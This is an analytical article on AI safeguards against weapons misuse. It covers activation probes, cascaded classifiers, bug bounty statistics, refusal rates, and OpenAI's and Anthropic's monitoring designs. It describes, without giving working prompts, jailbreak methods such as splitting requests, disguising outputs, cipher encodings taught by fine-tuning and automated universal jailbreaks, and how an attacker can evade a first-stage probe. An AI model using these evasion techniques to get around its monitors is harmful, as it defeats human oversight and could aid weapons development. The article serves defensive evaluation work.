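In their other transfer test, He and colleagues used text in encodings that hide its wording. Many companies let customers fine-tune a copy of a model on their own data, and a customer could use this to teach the model an encoding. To imitate this, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on each of five encodings, using ordinary chat and examples of how the encoding works. They then ran their biology probe unchanged, having trained it only on the original model and plain text.

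When the original model processed the encoded text, the probe's AUROC was between 61% and 64%, not far above chance. After fine-tuning, it was between 97% and 99%, compared with 99.90% on plain text. The other three probe designs tested improved similarly. The abstract by He and colleagues reports "over 98.85%", but their own probe exceeded that on only one of the five encodings.

The encoded text and the probe were the same in both cases, and only the model had changed. The probe must therefore have detected something the model computed when it decoded the text. This is good evidence that probes do more than match characters or tokens. It also shows an advantage over an external classifier, which would have to learn the encoding itself.

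In this test, the probe may be detecting the topic rather than harmful intent. Once the model has decoded a request about a pathogen, its activations also represent the topic, which may be enough to separate the request from ordinary chat. A test that could distinguish the two would encode both dangerous and legitimate biology questions and measure detection at low false-positive rates. He et al. report only AUROC for this test and didn't repeat it for chemistry.

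*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) had already reported a similar effect for general harmful requests. Probes trained on several fine-tuned models detected encoded requests with over 99% accuracy, including in encodings absent from the training data. The probes also did better than separate language models instructed to look for hidden messages. The harmless test cases included two models fine-tuned for work on proteins, which makes the study more relevant to biology than most. However, the paper describes the false-positive rates as "low to moderate", which could be too high for a public service.

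They also found that the signal for harm is spread over at least 100 independent directions in the activations, any of which could support an accurate probe. This may help explain why a fixed probe keeps working after fine-tuning, since fine-tuning would have to disturb the direction the probe uses to break it. It also means one probe can miss harmful content that shows up mainly in other directions.

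The fine-tuning by He and colleagues was fairly light and was not meant to fool the probe. A routine model update might change the activations more. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier work had not systematically tested whether unchanged probes stay reliable after a model update. A company would be wise to retest its probe after every update and retrain it if necessary.

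### Reading the prompt or the reply

A monitor that reads only the prompt, like Google's, can act before the model generates any output, but it must classify the request without using the model's response.

A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt can miss a harmful request that it would have detected earlier in the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested such probes on three models, where they caught about 95% of plain harmful requests but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. In every missed case where Doda could locate the original request within the template, the probe gave a high score at the request itself, but the score had fallen by the end of the prompt.

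Taking the highest score in the prompt caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt that resembled a harmful one. Doda also fitted a simple statistical model to the whole sequence of activations. This caught 90% to 95% of the missed jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless lookalikes, fewer than the last-token probe did. A streaming probe also reads every token, and its training addresses false alarms more directly, so it should avoid much of this problem without needing the reply.

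Another remedy is to add a short instruction after the user's message that asks for a classification, and to read the activations at the end of that instruction. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested this only on datasets that the probe had never seen. The instruction consistently improved detection, even when it contained no real criterion, and including the actual categories helped at low false-positive rates. This method is useful for screening prompts, but it doesn't score the reply as the model writes it.

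*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attacks that hide a harmful request by scattering its pieces through a longer text. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model started to reply, because the model put the pieces back together. The reply alone can also be misleading if it uses innocent names for dangerous materials, so their exchange classifier evaluates it together with the prompt. These attacks concerned weapons, so the finding applies directly to chemistry and biology. But the finding comes from external classifiers, and neither this work nor He and colleagues' isolates how much a probe gains from the reply.

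Research on general harmful content also supports monitoring during the reply. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) found that checking at intervals during generation worked substantially better than checking once at the end, although it used a second version of the language model as the judge. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that jailbreaks cause a sustained drift in activations as the model writes, with no single token standing out. If the same is true of weapons content, smoothing should lose little of the signal.

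*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, for diffusion language models, which refine a whole reply at once. These models compute activations for the reply before they settle on any words, whereas a model that writes from left to right has none until it starts writing. A classifier on the diffusion models' reply activations caught many attacks that a prompt classifier missed, mostly of one type. The prompt classifier did well on two other sets of attacks, so the benefit depends on the attack.

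In November 2026, Mitra added a notice to *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) that errors in the evaluation code left all the experimental results unsupported. The paper had reported that a probe on the first few tokens of a reply stopped a class of attack that defences reading the prompt had missed. This had seemed to be the strongest evidence for reading the reply.

Mitra's theoretical argument doesn't depend on those experiments. It says that if a defence acts only when the activations at one layer look different from harmless ones, it can't stop an attack whose activations look harmless at that layer. This is close to true by definition, and it applies equally to a defence that repeats the check at every token of the reply, so the argument gives no reason to expect that checking the reply will catch more.

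## What human red teaming shows about attackers who adapt

A person attacking a live system can change approach when blocked, which a recorded attack can't do. Anthropic has therefore paid outsiders to attack each new design of its weapons safeguards. The design with a streaming probe had the lowest rate of serious failures, but that rate is based on a single successful attack. Experts outside the bounty program also broke an earlier design that no bounty participant had fully broken.

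### Two ways past the older classifiers

The first Constitutional Classifiers checked the user's input and the model's output separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe two general kinds of attack that got past them. An attacker can use a reconstruction attack against the input classifier, splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts and having the model put them back together. An attacker can use an output obfuscation attack against the output classifier, getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless when read alone.

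Both methods give the guarded model extra work, and its answers get worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. The model got 74.2% right without an attack, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that each combined splitting with disguise. Each question has four options, so guessing would get 25% right. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

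A loss of that size is a serious problem for a novice, but attackers can choose their method and will prefer the one that reduces accuracy least. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues infer from the gap between the two results that attackers can probably find methods that reduce it less. Two attacks are a small sample, and multiple-choice accuracy is only a rough guide to the quality of a long laboratory procedure. Neither attack used a disguise that makes sense only alongside the prompt, so the effect of that kind of disguise on accuracy is unknown.

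### Why it helps to read both sides

Anthropic responded with the exchange classifier. It first evaluates the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, the classifier evaluates each new batch of tokens together with everything before it. It saves its earlier computations so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every batch.

When the model reassembles a split request in its reply, the result tends to resemble the encoded text that Anthropic's input classifiers are already trained to block, but those classifiers don't process the reply. A disguised answer is useful only if the user can understand it, and the key is usually in the prompt, which an exchange classifier also processes.

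The extra context helps less against disguises that a reader can understand without the prompt, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say many disguises are like this. They also found that the exchange classifier needed no special training, because they could use their ordinary input classifier and have it read the reply as well. A streaming probe already gets similar context from the model's activations.

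### How the bounty worked

Participants received eight questions about CBRN weapons and access to the guarded model. They had to find one strategy that would get the model to answer all eight in detail. The top reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round.

Language models graded the participants' answers. A model without safeguards first answered each question, and other model calls turned its answers into a rubric of key information. A participant's answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the answer from the model without safeguards. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if its answers pass on more than five of the eight questions. The 50% threshold is a convention, and an answer could pass without the one detail a novice lacks, or fail despite including it.

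The rounds differed in size, so the main measure is the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The team counted queries only from participants whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes.

The table gives the results. The last column is a 95% Poisson interval, calculated here from the published counts.

| Safeguard | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
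|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.0100–0.0320 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.0011–0.0320 |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.0029–0.0205 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001–0.0281 |

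Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design got the model to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours developing them. One attack on the single-exchange classifier did the same and took 100 hours to develop. No bounty participant got all eight answers at that level of detail from either of the last two designs.

The one high-risk vulnerability found in the probe system must have worked on at least six of the eight target questions. That makes it a universal jailbreak as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define the term, a strategy that works on a majority of the target questions. Anthropic nevertheless writes in its summary that no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak. The paper's own claim is narrower, that no attack produced answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded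 model's.

### Whether the ranking holds up

The Poisson distribution describes how much a count of rare, independent events varies by chance. The one vulnerability found in the probe system is compatible with any expected number from about 0.025 to 5.6. If the expected number were 5.6, red teamers would find one vulnerability or none in only 2.5% of rounds of the same size, the usual cutoff. Dividing both limits by 198, the number of queries in thousands, gives the interval in the table.

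All four intervals overlap, and the probe system's interval contains the estimated rates of the other three. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, however. If the probe system were no stronger than the oldest design, it would still have had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time, given the number of queries each received. The same calculation gives 51% for the probe system and its immediate predecessor, the cascade without a probe. The data therefore provide weak evidence that the probe system is better than the oldest design, and practically none that it is better than its predecessor.

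The last round was also too small to be conclusive. Even if participants had found nothing, the upper end of the interval for the probe system would have been 0.0186 per thousand, almost the same as the oldest design's estimated rate. If the true rates of the last two systems match the table, a study would need nearly 8 million queries on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 68,000 hours of work per system at the last round's pace.

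The evidence for reading both sides of the exchange is somewhat stronger. The three designs that do so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the one that doesn't. If the designs were equally strong, a split at least this favorable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. A stricter threshold doesn't explain the difference, since the oldest design refused more ordinary traffic than its successors. But I chose this grouping after the results were known, so the 4.5% figure overstates the evidence. The first exchange classifier was also a larger model than the output classifier it replaced, so some of the gain may come from the larger model being better at judging replies.

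The first, second and last designs also guarded different models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They may be right, but a more capable model might also lose less accuracy when an attack makes it split or disguise its work.

Before the third round, the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, for practice, which should have helped the attackers. The team also raised the top reward to $35,000, added a bonus for especially detailed answers, and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Participants then had less reason to submit an attack that worked on only six questions, which could have lowered the count. Access no longer used up credits, so participants could send more queries for each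 idea, which lowers the rate per query even if the safeguard is no stronger.

The last two rounds are the fairest pair to compare because they used the same revised rules, but they also show the least evidence of a difference of any pair.

The number of queries is an imperfect measure of red-teaming effort. The last round's 198,000 attempts took an estimated 1,736 hours. At nearly two attempts a minute, many were probably small variations on one idea. The Poisson calculation treats them as independent, so its intervals are too narrow. The probe system also faced fewer hours of human red teaming than the 2025 prototype, which withstood more than 3,000.

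Discovery times don't support the ranking. The only high-risk attack on the probe system took 30 hours to develop, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note is the longest minimum time for any of the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. The average for the cascade without a probe was 33 hours, slightly longer than the probe system's single time.

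### Experts and automated attackers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, using substantial effort and automated tools. In the bounty, 569,000 queries had produced no attack that got fully detailed answers to every question. A clean result from a bounty therefore doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, and the probe system's clean result came from about a third as many queries. The paper reports no comparable expert attack on the probe system, successful or not.

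Government testers have had similar success. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak that government red-teamers developed, which led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of only patching the vulnerability. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Model capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that differences in robustness usually come from "how much company effort and resource" goes into the defences.

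The gap between experts and bounty participants appeared again in June 2026, in computer security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a cyber safeguard with the same two-stage design as the weapons system. Participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work, and found no universal jailbreak. Only two attacks succeeded, each on a single task. None of the 2,000 submissions to a smaller private bounty succeeded.

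AISI's testers, by contrast, found a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single cyber questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it through a long one. AISI cautions that these results were interim and that the time spent doesn't measure how the safeguard compares with others. Bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, restrictions that a real attacker might not face. Most of them attacked Claude Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, with a probe trained for that model.

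Anthropic says it expects these cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. This aim is more modest than stopping every universal jailbreak, and it relies on Anthropic noticing a successful attack and responding quickly. Red teams have broken other companies' safeguards in similar times. AISI's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

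Automation may soon make human bounties a poor measure of what an attacker can do. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic then built its own automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports the comparison for eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairs of question and classifier, and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months.

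This is the most important recent result for biology because it means the best human submission can fall well short of the best available attack. But it doesn't give a failure rate. Anthropic compares the two kinds of attacker without publishing how detailed the answers were, whether one strategy worked on all eight questions, or whether the classifiers included a probe. A company's own system may also have advantages that an outsider lacks. The speed is useful to the defender because a two-day test can be part of every update.

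### Whether internal states are harder to fool

Anthropic argues that probes add protection as well as saving money. It says that an attacker can write inputs that manipulate the model's final output, but that manipulating its internal representations is much harder. It also says that the probe and the external classifier each catch things the other misses.

There is a good argument for the first claim. To answer a disguised question usefully, the model has to decode its meaning, so its activations should carry some trace of that meaning. A disguise that confuses an outside reader doesn't help the attacker if the model can decode it. The encoding experiment by He and colleagues fits this argument, since their probe detected encoded attacks once the model had learned to decode them.

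An attacker only has to keep the probe's one weighted sum low, which may be possible while the meaning remains elsewhere in the activations. The contrast between probes that read internal states and classifiers that read text is also limited, because an external classifier is itself a language model that computes its score from its own activations. A probe uses the activations of the guarded model, which is usually larger and may follow a disguise that a small classifier can't. But the attacker is already manipulating the guarded model, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues gave this as a reason why probes might do worse than external classifiers under direct attack.

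The 2024 workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* provides the most direct evidence for Anthropic's claim. It reports that activation monitors withstood adversarial pressure better than text classifiers at every level of attacker access, and that the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors. The paper covered harmful output in general, so the result may not apply to weapons content, where legitimate and dangerous questions are very similar.

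Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found a weaker version of the second effect on recorded weapons attacks. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and an external classifier's was lower than that between two external classifiers' scores. This makes the probe and a classifier together better at catching a fixed set of attacks, but it helps less against an attacker who can keep trying. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% get past both, but a persistent attacker can find one of those and build on it.

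Neither of the main offline studies of weapons probes tested attackers who adapt, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such tests would be necessary before real-world use. The encoding test that He and colleagues describe as "adaptive" used a fixed set of encodings, which nobody revised in response to the probe's scores. Their paper also cites research showing that attackers can evade activation monitors under some conditions.

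The 2026 bounty partly fills this gap. In the probe system, any exchange that the probe scores as harmless goes through without a second check. Participants found one successful attack in 1,736 hours, and they should have found many if the probe were easy to fool. This is reasonable evidence that the probe is hard to fool for people who can observe only whether the system answers. However, the probe was set to be sensitive, because its alarms led to a second check rather than a refusal. Claude's own refusal training may also have stopped some attacks.

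In the bounty, the probe system's failure rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the cascade with a text classifier as its first stage, so the results don't show that a probe is harder to fool than a text classifier. A fair comparison would put both kinds of first stage in front of the same model, randomly assign attackers to them, and include the automated tools that have now outperformed the bounty participants.

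## Cost, delay and refusals in two-stage systems

The probe system in the 2026 bounty was a cascade, in which a cheap first stage checks every exchange and a costlier second stage checks only the suspicious ones. The probe made the system about eight times cheaper to run than its predecessor. The probe's effect on refusals is less clear, because the best-known comparison uses a figure from a very different test.

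### Why the first stage can afford false alarms

A false alarm denies a user an answer if the monitor refuses requests by itself, but it only adds some computation and perhaps a short wait if the monitor escalates them to a second stage. Developers can therefore give a first stage a much lower threshold, which lets a weak monitor that uses little compute catch most attacks.

Suppose a probe has two settings. The strict one flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges and 70% of attacks, and the loose one flags 5.5% of harmless exchanges and 98% of attacks. Used alone on a million harmless exchanges, the loose probe would refuse 55,000, far too many for a public service. Used as a first stage, it would send those 55,000 to a better classifier instead. If that classifier clears all but 500 of them and confirms 95% of the attacks it receives, the cascade refuses 500 harmless exchanges, the same number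 as the strict probe alone, but stops about 93% of attacks instead of 70%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues applied this reasoning to their first cascade, which had no probe. They set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red teaming, and accepted that about 10% of traffic would go to the second stage.

A cascade can be slightly more accurate than its second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw this in 2025, when they put various low-compute monitors in front of the classifier that used the most compute. Their cascade, like Google's, benefited because its two monitors make different mistakes. At a low threshold, the first stage removes many more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct detections. The cascade can do worse than the first stage alone when the threshold is high, because it treats everything the first stage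 doesn't escalate as harmless.

Two suggested improvements to two-stage systems are to let the first stage give a final verdict on obvious attacks, as Google's cascade for Gemini does, and to include the first stage's score in the final decision, as Anthropic's production system does.

### How the two scores combine

In the production system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations escalates suspicious exchanges to an exchange classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. A weighted sum of the two logits then decides whether to stop the answer:

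z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Neither monitor alone determines whether the system refuses. Suppose, for illustration, that it refuses when the weighted sum of their logits is above zero. If the probe's logit is 3, the classifier's must be below −3.7 for the exchange to go through. If the probe's logit is only 0.5, anything below −0.6 is enough. The weights don't directly measure each monitor's influence, which also depends on how widely its logits vary.

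Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested pairs of monitors on the recorded weapons attacks by averaging their logits, with thresholds set on WildChat as before. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Pairing the Haiku classifier with the smaller external classifier helped only modestly, although that pair costs more to run. The probe probably helps more because its scores correlate less strongly with the Haiku classifier's than the smaller classifier's scores do.

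The team chose each pair's weights to minimize successful attacks on the same test set, so all the results are slightly inflated. Equal weights did almost as well when combining the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the tuning can't explain much of the gain.

These tests show that the monitors miss different attacks, but not whether they raise false alarms on different harmless exchanges. Since the probe's logit counts for about half of the final score, some of its extra false alarms on harmless science may remain even when the Haiku classifier alone would have cleared the exchange. The paper doesn't give the full system's refusal rate on scientific requests.

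### The cost arithmetic

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

total cost = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the first and second stages on an exchange, and f is the fraction of harmless exchanges that escalate (harmful ones are too rare to affect the cost).

The table applies the formula to the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, taking the cost of running the Haiku classifier on everything as 1.

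| System | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku classifier on all traffic | none | 1 | 1 |
| Small classifier on all traffic, Haiku classifier on 10% | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.433 |
| Probe on all traffic, Haiku classifier on 5.5% | about 0 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

In the cascade without a probe, the first stage, a small classifier, accounts for 77% of the compute. Reducing escalations would save little, because the total would still be 0.333 even if nothing escalated. Replacing the classifier with a probe that needs almost no compute cuts the total by a factor of 7.9, close to the factor of roughly 8 that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report.

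The team also reports a 40-fold saving, measured against the older single exchange classifier it built from Claude Haiku 3.5. The production system is about 18 times cheaper than running the new Haiku classifier on everything. The rest of the 40-fold saving comes from the newer classifier and more efficient software. The paper puts the saving from that upgrade at threefold, although its other figures imply about 2.3-fold. By either figure, the upgrade contributed at least as much as the cascade design to the 5.4-fold saving that the team reports for its first cascade.

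The largest published saving comes from an offline test, in which the probe and the Haiku classifier together stopped more recorded attacks than the classifier alone, using a hundredth of the compute. The probe decided alone unless its score passed a threshold, in which case the system averaged its logit with the classifier's. If the probe's own compute is negligible, only about 1% of exchanges reached the classifier, compared with 5.5% on live traffic. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a company facing attackers who adapt has good reason to send more exchanges to the classifier than a fixed set of attacks would require.

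The simple formula may also overstate the saving in live use, because it assumes that escalated exchanges have average length. Longer exchanges take more compute to check and give the probe more chances to raise an alarm. If escalated exchanges were three times as long as the others, 5.5% of exchanges would contain about 15% of the tokens, and the 18-fold saving would shrink to less than sevenfold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that the probe escalated 5.5% "of traffic", which could refer to exchanges or to tokens. The share also depends on the customers, and would probably be far higher than 5.5% for a company that uses the model only for microbiology.

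Anthropic puts the additional compute at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". This is consistent with the paper, where the production system uses 3.5% as much compute as the oldest design. If the oldest design still added about 24% to running costs, as in 2025, the new one would add about 0.8%. But the live test was on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Haiku classifier needs the same compute whichever model it guards, so the percentage is higher for a model that uses less compute. If a model used a fifth as much as Opus 4.0, the 1% would become 5%.

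### A month of live traffic

Anthropic ran the production system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, recording the system's decisions without blocking any answers. The probe would have escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. If both figures count the same units, the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. A probe that refused everything it flagged at the same threshold would have blocked all 110.

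Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, whose refusal rate it gives as 0.38%. The 0.38% is the statistically insignificant rise in refusals from the 2025 test on 5,000 conversations, which used classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues provide a better comparison in the 2026 paper, where they also measured refusals on live traffic for their own version of the older design and for the two systems that followed it.

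| Safeguard | Compute, oldest design = 100 | Live refusal rate | Refusals per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 730 |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 500 |

By these figures, the probe system refuses about a third less often than the oldest design, a much smaller improvement than 87%. It refuses about 39% more often than the cascade without a probe. Adding the probe therefore seems to have saved a lot of compute and slightly increased refusals, perhaps because the probe is more sensitive to scientific text.

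Even this comparison is imperfect, because the systems guarded different models, which probably had different users. The paper describes the table's rates as coming from the first week after each deployment, but in the text it attributes the 0.05% to the month-long shadow test. It also doesn't give the number of queries, so we can't calculate how much of the gap between 0.036% and 0.050% might be due to chance. With several million queries per system, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, but differences in traffic still could.

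The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries, including harmful ones that the system correctly flagged, although Anthropic's summary calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are usually close because attacks are rare, but a few real attacks can matter when the rate is this low. If one query in 10,000 were a real attempt to get weapons information and the system caught every one, a fifth of its refusals would be correct. The flag rate is therefore best read as an approximate upper limit on the false-positive rate. It doesn't show how well the system detects attacks, since a monitor that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero.

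A shadow deployment can't show how users react to refusals. A scientist might rephrase a blocked question and trigger the filter again, or give up and use another service. If 0.05% of queries were refused at random, someone who sent 1,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. The chance is probably much higher for a virologist.

### Waiting for the check

A safeguard can delay answers to users, and it can be late in stopping harmful ones. Holding text back for longer gives the filter more time to act before the user sees it, so reducing one delay can increase the other.

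The probe should add very little waiting time. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that it can score a reply while the model is generating it, whereas a separate classifier is always at least one forward pass (one run of the text through that classifier) behind. A small separate classifier that checks only the prompt doesn't have to delay the reply, since it can run in parallel with the larger model. These arguments are based on how the software works, and neither of Anthropic's papers on probes reports a delay in milliseconds. Alfano and colleagues did time a probe, but theirs monitors computer crime on a different model.

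Escalation probably adds more delay. A second stage that starts partway through an exchange has no saved computations from earlier, so it presumably has to process the whole text, often many thousands of tokens, before giving a score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that two-stage systems increase latency, but only for a small fraction of inputs. The 5.5% figure from the live test gives an idea of that fraction, but the length of the delay is unpublished.

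While the second stage runs, the software can keep showing new text or hold it back. Suppose the check takes half a second and the model writes 80 tokens a second. If the software keeps showing text, the user sees another 40 tokens of a harmful answer, perhaps two sentences. If it holds the text back, the user waits half a second, and the wait is unnecessary about 109 times out of 110. That delay seems reasonable for a weapons filter, although someone whose work constantly triggers the probe would notice it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues don't say which approach Anthropic takes.

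Anthropic has measured only one part of the delay, the amount of harmful text that users see before a flag, and only for the older external classifiers, in the 2025 check of 10,000 attack outputs. There is no equivalent figure for the probe system because the offline tests ignored how late a flag came. The bounty presumably covered some of this risk, since a participant could have submitted an answer that the filter cut off late.

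A cascade also adds a connection that can fail. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues warn that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks, and recommend testing the whole system. One case to test is an overloaded second stage. If the software lets escalated exchanges through when the classifier doesn't respond in time, an attacker benefits from the overload. If it blocks them, the service could refuse one exchange in 18.

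### Attacks that never reach the second stage

If the probe scores an attack below the escalation threshold, the system never runs the Haiku classifier on it or computes the weighted sum. A cascade's detection rate is therefore the share of attacks that the first stage escalates multiplied by the share of those that the final score flags. If the probe escalates only 90% of attacks, the system can't stop more than 90%, however good the second stage is.

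Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that the first stage's misses matter more against adaptive attackers than tests on recorded attacks suggest. An attacker who can reliably keep the weaker monitor's score low doesn't have to defeat the stronger classifier. A first stage that uses little compute but misses slightly more recorded attacks than a more compute-intensive one could therefore be much worse in practice. Their finding that a cascade can outperform its second stage alone came from a fixed test set, and they caution that it may not hold against adaptive attackers.

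The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. Escalating 11% of traffic instead of 5.5% would roughly double the cost of the production system, but it would still cost only a quarter as much as the older cascade, which has no probe. Anthropic could send 43% of traffic to the Haiku classifier for the same cost as the older cascade. The saving from the probe could therefore fund a more cautious system, although more users would have to wait for a second check and refusals would probably rise.

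Another option is to send a random sample of cleared exchanges to the second stage. Checking 1% of them would raise the cost from 0.055 to about 0.064. This would catch very few single attacks, but if someone used a universal jailbreak for 300 queries that all evaded the probe, the second stage would have a 95% chance of examining at least one. It would still have to detect the attack, and by then the attacker might already have most of the answers. The paper describes no such sampling in Anthropic's system.

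### OpenAI's topic filter

OpenAI also uses a two-tier monitor for biology and chemistry, but its first tier checks for subject matter instead of for signs of harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Some of these classifiers read the model's activations, and others are updated versions of those in earlier releases. If any classifier flags the content, the content goes to the second tier, a language model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety. This model determines which category, if any, the response falls into on a written list of threats, and the system blocks responses in the high-risk categories.

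Cunningham, Wei and colleagues draw the same contrast with OpenAI's earlier monitors, since their own first stage is designed to detect jailbreak attempts directly. A topic is easier to label than harmful intent, and a false claim to be a vaccine researcher doesn't change the topic of a question about a virus. But a topic filter has to escalate all ordinary biology too, so the compute the system uses depends on how much of the traffic is about biology. If 3% of a service's conversations concern the subject, the second tier runs on at least 3% of them. For a biotechnology company, it might run on nearly all of them, and the filter would save almost no compute. OpenAI's description of the monitor gives no escalation rate or compute figure to compare with Anthropic's.

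The difference between filtering by topic and probing for harm may be smaller in practice than it sounds, because tests on recorded attacks suggest that probes trained to detect harm also rely partly on the topic. Like any first stage, a topic filter can be evaded, and a conversation that disguises its subject well enough never reaches the second stage. Using several classifiers and escalating when any of them flags a conversation reduces this risk. If two classifiers each missed 5% of dangerous conversations independently, only 0.25% would get past both, although the real figure would be higher if the same disguise worked on both.

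For uses it considers higher-risk, OpenAI adds another system, first deployed with GPT-5.6. Classifiers check the model's activations for signs that it may be about to produce harmful content. If they detect any, the service pauses the text while a separate check runs, then either blocks the answer or resumes it. This design is much closer to Anthropic's probe cascade. The pause makes the user wait, but it is meant to limit how much harmful text gets out.

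Safeguards that catch more harmful requests can also refuse more benign ones, as happened in an outside test of OpenAI's models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, sent harmful and benign biology requests to GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. According to the system card, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.05%, which covers all traffic, nearly all of it presumably unrelated to biology. SecureBio's test also counted evasive answers as refusals, and its results reflect the model's own refusal training as well as the monitor.

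A later test separates the two to some extent. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the next model, with its biology classifiers turned off, rarely refused the requests in one misuse benchmark. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them throughout the assessment. The classifiers had apparently compensated for a failure in the model's own training, which OpenAI corrected after SecureBio reported it. This is only one benchmark, and the summary doesn't specify which tier blocked the requests, but the result shows a practical advantage of adding a separate monitor to refusal training.

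## Biology filters in public use in 2026

Most public information about a biology filter in everyday use comes from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, then loosened the restrictions in stages. The company has published how much less often the filter now interrupts people, but not what share of harmful requests it catches.

### A deliberately broad filter

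Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, and told the user. Selected organizations got the same model as Fable 5 with some filters lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. US export controls soon interrupted access, and Anthropic was preparing to restore Fable 5 worldwide when Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reported on the company's new software for researchers.

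Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it broadened its filtering because it had become concerned about well-resourced groups doing dangerous research, and because its models had become better at practical science. In one test, without any training for the task, its models did better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy.

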